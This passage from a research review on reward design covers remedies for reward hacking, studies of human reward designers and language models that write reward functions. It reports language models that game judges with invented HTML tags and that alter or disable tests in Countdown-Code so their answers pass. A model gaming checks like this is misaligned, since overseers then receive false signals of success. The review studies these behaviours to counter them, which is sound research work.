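With the judge and no penalty, the 1.5B model ended up far worse than it started. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage. In the 0.5B model's runs, the researchers saw answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. With the rule-based reward, which was much harder to exploit, the same kind of penalty lowered the 0.5B model's score by about 8 points and did not help the 1.5B model.

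### Gradient regularisation

The last row of the table shows the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose instead. They argue that many hacks depend on odd details, such as a particular pattern of brackets, so the reward drops sharply if the answer changes slightly. Real quality should vary more smoothly. Their method therefore steers training away from policies whose reward would change steeply with small changes to the network's parameters. It maximises

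average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where the gradient measures that steepness and γ here is the strength of the penalty, not the discount factor. Estimating the extra term requires a second gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters. In one setup, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small beside the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

Gradient regularisation gave the best accuracy in all four columns. The 1.5B results appear to come from single runs, but the 0.5B results are averages of three runs, and their differences are much larger than the variation between seeds. On MATH, a harder set of problems, with a rule-based reward, the method reached 57.6 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for ordinary training. After step 250, ordinary training lost accuracy on the hardest questions while still improving slightly on some of the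 easiest.

A better reward still helped more than a better penalty. The 1.5B model reached 72.9 per cent with the rule and no penalty, compared with 67.8 per cent with the judge and gradient regularisation.

The mathematical argument for the method assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose between separate tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a hack whose reward does not depend on fine details. Disabling the test in Countdown-Code might be such a hack, because it earns full reward on every problem however the model words the rest of its answer. They did not see this problem in their experiments, but none of those experiments included such a loophole.

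### Discounting unreliable rewards

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the influence of answers the reward model may have misjudged. The method applies to learned reward models, which score an answer with a weighted sum of numerical features. GRPO-style training compares each answer with its group's average, so a small error in the reward model matters most when it puts an answer on the wrong side of that average.

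For each answer, the method calculates how far the weights in the sum would have to move before the answer switched sides:

Δ = distance of the reward from the group average ÷ distance of the features from the group average

It then multiplies the answer's usual update by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error the designer wants to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers both have features at a distance of 1. If one answer's reward is 0.5 above average, Δ is 0.5 and its update is 80 per cent of the usual size. If the other answer's reward is only 0.05 above average, Δ is 0.05 and the factor is −1, so training makes that answer less likely instead of more likely.

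Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. A stronger model judged how often each method's answers beat reference answers. The same model had labelled the pairs of answers used to train the reward model, but it was not used in the reinforcement learning. Every method in the table used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty or another safeguard. The last column gives the best of three earlier remedies.

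| Task and model | Before training | Ordinary training | With discounting | Best earlier remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
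| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

The largest gain was for Pythia 1B, whose small reward model quickly became inaccurate. The method made no clear difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, where an earlier remedy did much better. The method also did not replace the KL penalty. When the researchers reduced β from 0.01 to 0.001, quality collapsed with and without discounting. Because the method targets judgements that a small error could reverse, it would probably miss a hack that the reward model rates far above average.

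The large gain for Pythia 1B also depends on a weak baseline. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same model on the same summarisation task, with the same stronger model as judge. The model trained with ordinary GRPO and a KL penalty won 62.2 per cent of comparisons. Periodically replacing the penalty's reference model with the current policy raised this to 78.1 per cent. The two setups differ in other ways, so these percentages can't be used to rank the remedies, but they show how much the result of ordinary training depends on its settings. Ono and colleagues also used the stronger judge's scores to choose the settings for every method, and a developer might not have those scores.

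### Adding information about correctness

None of these three remedies gives the training program information about which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that without such information no method can guarantee both fewer hacks and no loss of correct answers. Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B, one of which is correct and the other a hack. The verifier gives the same rewards whichever one is correct, so the training records are also the same. Any change that favours A therefore helps if A is correct and does harm if A is the hack. A remedy can still work in practice if hacks differ from correct answers in some predictable way, such as by depending on odd details.

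The paper's remedy checks some of the accepted answers for correctness. It lowers the probability of the hacks it finds, but removes the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, so probability moves from hacks to correct answers. In the digit task, checking every accepted answer raised final correctness from 2.2 to 97.2 per cent, and checking a random quarter raised it to 95.2 per cent. A quarter was probably enough because all the hacks were alike, and rare or varied hacks would be harder to catch.

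Khalifa and colleagues compared cheaper sources of information, using the Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to hack from o4-mini's examples. All of the following kept hacking below 20 per cent but affected honest problem-solving differently.

| Remedy | Honest solutions |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to change the tests | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Levelled off near 40% |
| Instruction to hack during training, removed afterwards | Fell early, then partly recovered |
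| Lower reward for detected hacks | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing hacks from the examples before training | Reached about 78%, the highest |

Filtering the examples requires checking each one for correctness, but only once. Lowering the reward requires detecting hacks throughout training. This is easy in Countdown-Code because every hack alters either the test or the given problem, so comparing the files with the originals reveals the change. With the lowered reward, a hack still earned between 0.25 and 0.75, more than an honest failure but less than the 1 given for a correct solution. Larger penalties worked better. On HumanEval, they also reduced the share of tricks among solutions that passed the visible tests from 38 to 15 per cent.

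*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used demonstrations differently on the same task, adding a learned reward that favours answers resembling them. Although 10 per cent of the demonstrations contained hacks, the model hacked very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward. The method depends on most demonstrations showing the desired behaviour.

A developer with an accurate but expensive verifier can also use it only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier on every tenth step mostly repaired the runs whose accuracy had levelled off, but only slightly slowed the collapse caused by "python". Using it on every second step prevented that collapse. In most cases the models kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

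## Studies of people designing reward functions

Most people who write reward functions work by trial and error. They try a reward, watch the trained agent, adjust the numbers and train again. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward this way. Trial and error catches faults that show up during training, but it can miss those that appear only with another algorithm, a longer run or a new environment.

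### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the rewards in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive simulated or real cars. They examined ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. They proposed eight checks for any reward function, where failing any of the first four reveals a fault and failing any of the last four is a warning.

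| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 |
| Does it rank two trips differently from people? | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept more risk than people would? | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenager would have |
| Does it encourage bad behaviour seen in trained agents? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track |
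| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count. Passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count one outcome twice? | No count. Separate penalties for collisions and repairs would overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Is the published description of the problem incomplete? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

The 13 papers that failed the first check rewarded habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. These habits often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Eight of the 13 were examined in detail, and none of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, as potential-based shaping would be.

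For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared the returns of two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. The crash can have the higher return if the reward for progress is too large. For example, with 1 point per metre and a crash penalty of 100, crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip returns 400, and staying parked returns 0.

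The third check asks how many crashes a reward will tolerate before staying parked becomes the better choice. Suppose a completed trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Five completed trips then make up for one crash. If the route is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. By this measure, the strictest of the nine rewards would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, according to a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

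A realistic crash penalty could teach an untrained agent never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. Their calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers' agents were trained with it. The checks therefore test whether a reward describes the task correctly, and do not predict how the trained cars drove.

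Trial and error probably explains why the review found no catastrophic loopholes, since designers would have noticed them and changed the reward. The racing car's fault was less obvious. Its reward function rewarded staying in the middle of the track, so the car did not learn the fastest line through the bends.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

It is hard to tell from a published paper what the designer tried and why. Booth and colleagues therefore watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, where the task metric is known exactly. The participants, from four US research universities, were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a course that covered it in depth.

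Each session lasted an hour. Participants chose the four numbers in the reward function, the algorithm and its hyperparameters, trained at least three agents, and talked through their decisions as they worked. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination, and the researchers then trained an agent with it. Participants were paid $40, and the ten whose agents spent the most time sated received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid. Many of them struggled, so the other 18 got a 4×4 grid.

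To test the reward separately from the training, the researchers used value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy from a complete description of the task instead of learning by trial and error. The test had four steps:

1. Compute the best policy for the metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1], with a discount factor of 0.99.
2. Compute the best policy for the participant's reward with the participant's discount factor.
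3. Run each policy for 100 episodes and count the sated time steps.
4. Call the reward valid for that layout if the two policies score the same.

The second step matters because changing the discount factor alone can make a reward invalid. The researchers repeated the test for the different placements of food and water.

| Placement of food and water | 6×6 grid | 4×4 grid | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
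| Adjacent corners (easier) | 10 of 12 valid | 15 of 18 valid | 83% |
| Opposite corners, as far apart as possible | 4 of 12 valid | 10 of 18 valid | 47% |

More than half of the participants therefore submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some layouts. Each new agent got a randomly chosen layout, so a participant who trained only a few agents might never have seen the hardest layout.

All but one participant (97 per cent) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone. Participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards, and only two people tried just one. About half pointed out a specific mistake before changing their reward. Others picked numbers by intuition, from what they had heard from colleagues, or at random.

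### Rewards that participants tried and abandoned

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had overfitted their rewards. They trained new agents on every reward a participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted a participant's final reward as overfit if one they had abandoned beat it by at least 20,000 sated steps with any of the three algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, that is four steps per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted.

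One participant, P20, tried the reward function [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], and DDQN agents trained with it were sated for about 28 steps per episode. P20 then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], and agents trained with that were sated for about one step in every five episodes. The submitted numbers are roughly a hundred times the earlier ones, so the change of scale may have caused much of the drop.

The figure of 68 per cent probably overstates the problem. A typical participant's final reward was compared with about three abandoned rewards under each of three algorithms, and losing one of those nine comparisons was enough for the participant to be counted. Each score was the average of only ten runs. In the same researchers' computational experiments, one DDQN average fell by more than 90,000 steps when they repeated it with more runs, so some gaps of 20,000 could be due to chance. The test also counts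 participants who chose a poor reward, even if that reward did no better with their own algorithm.

### Rating states without adding up rewards

The researchers sorted the participants' remarks into themes to find out why so many rewards were invalid. The most important mistake was rating how good each state is and using the ratings as rewards. Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent described something like this. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate, or that it matters how often the agent visits a state.

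Participant P25 arrived in this way at the invalid reward discussed earlier, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], whose best policy is to drink forever. P25 thought being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, and so rated being only hungry above being only thirsty. Adding up the rewards for a trip from the water to the food reveals the mistake. If the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there before becoming thirsty, it can eat ten times on average, and thirst returns with the last meal.

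| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating, not thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Last meal, as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

An agent that spends the same 29 steps drinking earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. Even a successful trip therefore earns less than drinking, and on most trips the agent gets thirsty again before it can eat.

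If the food is only three steps away, a successful trip earns 6.85 in 17 steps, compared with 5.1 for drinking. After allowing for the trips that thirst cuts short, going for food is better by only about 0.2 per attempt. A designer who tested the layout with the nearest food could see the agent eat and conclude that the reward was sound.

To fix the reward function, the designer would have to remove the reward for standing at the water and also reduce the penalty on the way back, for example from −1 to −0.1. If the designer only lowered the reward from 0.3 to 0, the successful nine-step trip would earn −0.35, because the penalty would still cancel out the meals, while drinking would earn 0. Another participant, P5, pointed out during the session that the agent would incur the penalty on its way back to the water.

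Participants did not always avoid this problem, even when they knew about it. P23 explained that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, especially when combined with a negative reward for being both hungry and thirsty, because the agent would collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], had both features and was invalid when food and water were in opposite corners.

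### What an hour with students can show

The study shows that people with training in reinforcement learning can get a reward wrong even when it has only four numbers and they can see the metric. It is weaker evidence of how often professionals do so. Twenty-nine of the 30 participants were students, and with so small a sample, a 47 per cent success rate is compatible with a true rate of about 30 to 64 per cent. Professionals might have weeks to test a reward and colleagues to review it, but they also face tasks with more reward terms and less obvious metrics. The driving papers had similar faults, even though that work was not done under a one-hour limit.

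The bonus also depended on how well the trained agent performed, not on whether the reward was valid, so a participant could sensibly submit an invalid reward if agents trained on it ate often. The heavy use of shaping may partly reflect habits from harder tasks, where shaping is often necessary. Participants could not know that the plain metric would work until they tried it.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

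A designer can look for mistakes like P25's by comparing whole episodes instead of single states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns this idea into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A person ranks several trajectories from best to worst, the reward ranks them by their returns, and the coefficient is Kendall's τ_b between the two rankings:

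(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

The paper's example again uses a car, with returns of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which returns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average.

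| | Return | Rank by return | Rank by a cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four options make six pairs. The rankings order five of the pairs the same way and differ on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If a crash returned −90, the gamble would return 0 and tie with staying parked, and the coefficient would be 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91. With any larger penalty, the coefficient would be 1.

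A coefficient of 1 means only that the reward ranks these four options in the same order as the person does. With a crash at −100, ten safe trips would still make up for one crash. Detecting this would require adding a gamble with a smaller chance of a crash to the options. The authors therefore recommend ranking trajectories that differ widely, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those computed from 1,200.

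The coefficient can be computed without training an agent and, unlike EPIC, without a correct reward for comparison. In tasks that never end, multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping if the trajectories being compared start in the same way.

### Two user studies of the coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They worked from a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's but was generated from the task metric. Each participant tried three kinds of help. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better on the task metric than agents trained on the other, averaged over three algorithms and many settings.

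| Help | Correct choices | Workload, from 1 (low) to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with a chart comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants who saw the coefficients could simply pick the reward with the higher one. The study therefore provides more evidence about the coefficient than about people's understanding of rewards. For these pairs, the coefficient was a good guide to which reward would train the better agent. In practice, someone also has to produce the ranking, and the study did not count the time this takes.

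Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, had to choose eight reward weights for a version of LunarLander so that the probe would land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new return for each clip. Six participants also saw the coefficient.

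Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time in the group that saw the coefficient and 20 per cent in the other group (p = 0.042). The group that saw the coefficient also reported about 30 per cent less workload. The success rates are very imprecise, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points respectively. The group that didn't see the coefficient had only five people, so its figures almost certainly mean that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. If one more person in that group had designed a reward that worked, the gap between the groups would have roughly halved.

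Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program learn the weights from all 148 comparisons by maximising a smooth approximation of the coefficient. Agents trained on the learned rewards landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, about as often as agents trained on the rewards people had tuned with the coefficient. Agents trained on LunarLander's default reward landed every time.

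### Asking designers about trade-offs

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a method in which designers don't choose weights directly. The designer first lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, are both ways to save time. The designer then finds a measurable quantity for each remaining objective, removes redundant ones, and answers questions about hypothetical outcomes.

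Suppose a trip's reward depends only on its duration and price, and an hour is worth between $0 and $64 to the passenger. The first question might be whether the passenger would pay $32 to save an hour. Each answer halves the range, so six answers narrow it to $1. With more than two quantities, the method narrows a region of possible weights in the same way. Because the questions are about total outcomes, the designer does not have to work out how rewards add up over time.

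The process still depends on the designer's measurements and answers. Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, but this would also penalise a car for braking hard to avoid a collision. Each answer permanently rules out some of the possible weights, so one mistaken answer can exclude the correct ones. Shi and Knox present the method and its theory but leave open how well designers would do with it.

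### Treating a written reward as evidence

The aids above help a person write a better reward. Another approach assumes that the reward will contain mistakes and changes how the agent interprets it. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for this approach. People choose a reward based on what they believe about the task and the robot. If those beliefs are wrong, there may be no reward that both looks right to the person and makes the robot do what the person expects.

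Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that the designer had certain training environments in mind and chose a reward that works well there:

probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(c × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here c measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent uses this formula and Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards the designer might have had in mind.

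In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets that it might meet lava. The robot considers two possible true rewards, one in which a lava square costs nothing extra and one in which it costs 10. No training map contains lava, so the written reward leads to equally good behaviour in both cases and gives the robot no evidence about which is true. On a new map, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes eight steps and avoids lava. At a cost of 1 per step, the direct route is worth −5 or −15 and the detour −8, so a robot that prepares for the worst case takes the detour.

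In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the designer had not given them a way to recognise lava. The method worked less well when the robot first classified each square as a known terrain type, since it could then mistake lava for the target. Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold.

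Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not test their method with human designers. The Hungry Thirsty study partly supports their main assumption, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones. But five of the 30 rewards were invalid even in the easier layouts, and an agent that treated those as good evidence would draw the wrong conclusion. Their method also assumes that designers' errors are unsystematic, whereas most participants had the same habit of rating states one at a time.

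### A separate reward for each environment

A designer can write several rewards that disagree if each is treated only as evidence of the true reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), people wrote a separate reward for each environment. A program then looked for true rewards under which the behaviour each written reward led to in its own environment would be good, and the robot planned with the average of those true rewards.

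Two studies compared designing a separate reward for each environment, from which a program estimated the true reward, with the usual practice of finding one reward that works in every environment. In the first, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Averaged over both tasks, separate design took 51 per cent less time. In environments the participants had not seen, it also led to 70 per cent less regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Separate design still led to less regret when the program also treated the single reward as evidence about the true reward, so the benefit did not come from the inference alone.

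In further experiments, separate design worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. When every environment contained all five, each was as hard to design for as the whole set, and the two methods did about equally well. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, separate design still led to less regret, but the difference in time was no longer significant.

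Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants did not have to decide what good behaviour was. A planning program then computed the robot's path from the reward weights. The results therefore do not show whether separate design would help with a learning agent, which may fail to find the best policy even when the reward is good.

### Choosing the next environment to test

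Both methods depend on which environments the designer considers. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) used a program to propose environments. The program keeps a set of candidates for the true reward that fit what the designer has written so far. It then searches for an environment where a revised reward from the designer would rule out as many candidates as possible. The candidates tend to lead to different behaviour in these environments, so the current reward is likely to fail there. In Hungry Thirsty, a designer who had only seen food close to the water might be shown a layout with the two far apart.

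He and Dragan tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car that had to change lanes among other vehicles and obstacles. Each expert revised the reward over four rounds, with new traffic situations chosen by the program, at random, or by how crowded the road was. Rewards designed with the program's choices led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, when the researchers tested them in new situations.

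Less crowded roads were sometimes more useful tests. In one of the program's proposals, there were only two other vehicles on the road, and the current reward made the car crash into one of them. In other proposals, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. These near misses broke none of the researchers' rules, but the experts rated them as bad driving.

The program has to plan a route for every possible reward in every environment it considers. This was feasible for a simple simulated car, but He and Dragan note that training a reinforcement learning agent each time would take far too much computing. The program is also limited to situations that its simulator can produce. If the designer of the grass-and-dirt robot had built a simulator without lava, the program could not have proposed a map with lava.

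## Tests of language models as reward designers

Language models can now do much of the trial and error of designing rewards. A model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one after seeing the results. One search can try dozens of rewards without supervision. But the search needs a score to choose the best reward, and any fault in that score affects which rewards are kept.

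### One round of the search

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. One round went like this:

1. A language model read a description of the task and the simulator's code, without the benchmark's own reward, and wrote eight reward functions.
2. A program checked that the code of all eight worked. All of them passed.
3. PPO trained one policy on each reward for a million steps.
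4. The program measured how often each policy pressed the button. The best succeeded 89 per cent of the time and the worst never did.
5. The program kept the best reward and showed the model how its parts, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version.

The next round starts from the revised reward. Training the policies takes most of the computing, so rejecting bad rewards before training would save computing, but this is difficult. In later runs, the researchers checked whether each new reward gave an expert demonstration a higher return than random movements, and all of the about 600 rewards passed.

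### Eureka

Ma and colleagues introduced this kind of search in 2023 with Eureka, which used GPT-4. For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each and tried 16 rewards per round, or up to 400 in total. They tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and compared its final rewards with those that reinforcement learning researchers had written for the benchmarks.

Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the human ones on 24 of the 29 tasks (83 per cent), and the average improvement was 52 per cent. To average over tasks with different units, Ma and colleagues used the score

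(Eureka − metric as reward) ÷ |human reward − metric as reward|

where each term is the task metric of agents trained on that reward. If agents trained on the metric itself score 2, agents trained on the human reward 6 and agents trained on Eureka's reward 8, the result is 6/4 = 1.5, an improvement of 50 per cent. The researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme results would not dominate the average.

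The detailed feedback seemed to help. When the language model saw only the task metric, not the parts of the reward, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. When Eureka started from human-written rewards, it improved on them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities a reward should include but are less skilled at combining them.

The human rewards had an advantage because other researchers had tuned the training settings to make them work well. Eureka also had an advantage, because it selected its rewards with the same metric later used to grade them. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the results.

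A high score on the metric did not always mean the behaviour people wanted. Ma and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to run and measured its success by speed. In a second version, a person described what was wrong with each gait. When 20 students watched videos of both robots, a large majority preferred the one trained with the person's comments, although it ran a little more slowly.

### RDA and judging by video

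Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, so two policies that fail in different ways can produce similar feedback for the language model. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the benchmark score with ratings from a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text. In this method, called RDA, the model splits the instruction into subtasks, watches each trained policy, rates every subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. The reward whose policy has the highest average rating goes into the next round.

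In one task, a humanoid had to stand behind a package, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. An early policy leaned on the package with its torso. The benchmark counted this as complete success, but the policy scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. The vision model detected the weak hand contact, and RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the contact value of whichever hand was touching less firmly. With contact values of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the robot would get only a tenth of that reward. By the last round, the score for following the instruction had risen to 0.68. Eureka's policy, which threw the package, scored 0.28.

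The table shows averages over 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. Each cell gives the score for following the instruction, then the success rate.

| Reward | Tabletop tasks | Humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.47 / slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.08 |

Most of RDA's advantage came from analyzing videos of the policies. In a test on two tasks, adding this analysis to a version of Eureka raised its score for following the instruction from 0.35 to 0.82. But the scores came from GPT-4.1, not from people, and RDA had selected its rewards using GPT-5, a later model from the same developer. If the two models tend to make the same errors, the scores overstate RDA's advantage.

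### Six methods with similar budgets

Many other methods followed Eureka, but their developers tested them with different language models, training programs and tasks. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced a benchmark called BIRD to make them comparable. BIRD describes each method as a list of settings for the same search loop, so methods that share a setting run the same code for it. It includes 14 published methods, and the researchers compared six of them.

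| Method | How it searches | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward from the last round | 40 |
| REvolve | Keeps several groups of rewards and changes or combines good ones | 40 |
| RF-Agent | Builds a tree of revisions and can return to earlier branches | 40 |
| R* | Adds to Eureka by swapping parts between rewards and refitting their numbers | 40 |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and revises it without ranking | 4 |
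| RDA | Revises the reward whose policy the vision model rated highest | 40 |

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. The 21 tasks came from four suites. In Meta-World, a robot arm opens drawers and moves objects, and in MuJoCo, simple bodies run, swim or balance. In Assistax, a robot feeds, scratches or otherwise helps a patient, and in HumanoidBench, a humanoid walks or crawls. CARD ran only on Meta-World and MuJoCo. Within each suite, every policy was trained with the same learning algorithm for the same number of steps.

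REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did best. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty in the results. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect given that it used a tenth of the training.

Later rounds helped less and less. The researchers suggest that most of the rewards are weighted sums and that later revisions mainly adjust the weights. The revised rewards came no closer overall to the benchmark's own reward, as measured by EPIC distance, even as the policies improved.

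The researchers also tested how to divide a fixed number of attempts between rounds by having Eureka try 16 rewards on each of ten Meta-World tasks, in anything from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three, which included fitting a peg into a hole. Feedback from earlier attempts was therefore useful on some of the harder tasks.

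### Thirty design choices and a simple recipe

BIRD has more than 300 settings. The researchers picked 30 choices, some from earlier methods and some of their own, and added each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They ran each combination on nine tasks with five seeds. Four choices clearly helped:

- **Best checkpoint.** Judge the saved policy that earned the most reward under the candidate reward function, instead of the last policy saved.
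- **Task success.** Rank the rewards by how often their policies complete the task.
- **Summaries.** Give the language model a summary of the results.
- **Short history.** Show the language model the last four turns of the search.

Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would look helpful by chance with a 95 per cent interval, so one of the four may be luck. The other 26 had small or uncertain effects, including writing tips for reward design, larger populations of rewards and feedback on each part of the reward. Feedback on the parts had seemed important in Ma and colleagues' experiments, but it did not clearly help with these tasks and methods.

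To test whether the benefits of simple design choices would combine, the researchers started from RDA and tried 24 combinations on four Meta-World tasks. The last combination, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA. The language model writes down the idea behind each reward as well as the code. The search uses the best checkpoint. The vision model gives a continuous score twice. It also sees simulator state data as well as images. The search keeps its current reward unless a new one does better.

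On the four tasks, ERA-U's average success rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.32). Some of this lead may be luck, since ERA-U was the best of 24 attempts. ERA-U also trained 40 policies per search, more than most of the earlier combinations did, so part of its lead over them may come from training more policies.

The comparison on new tasks is better evidence. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, clearly ahead of RDA. ERA-S works the same way as ERA-U but selects rewards by the benchmark's own signal instead of the vision model's rating. The order was the same without the seven tasks used during development. The ranking counts how often one method's runs beat another's, so it does not show the size of the gain on new tasks.

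### High scores and human ratings

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of its authors watched 257 short videos of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They used five-point scales to rate completion (whether the robot had done the task) and naturalness (whether it had done it the way they expected).

The table shows the rank correlation between completion ratings and the benchmark's score for the same episode. The last two columns show both measures converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

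| Suite | Videos | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

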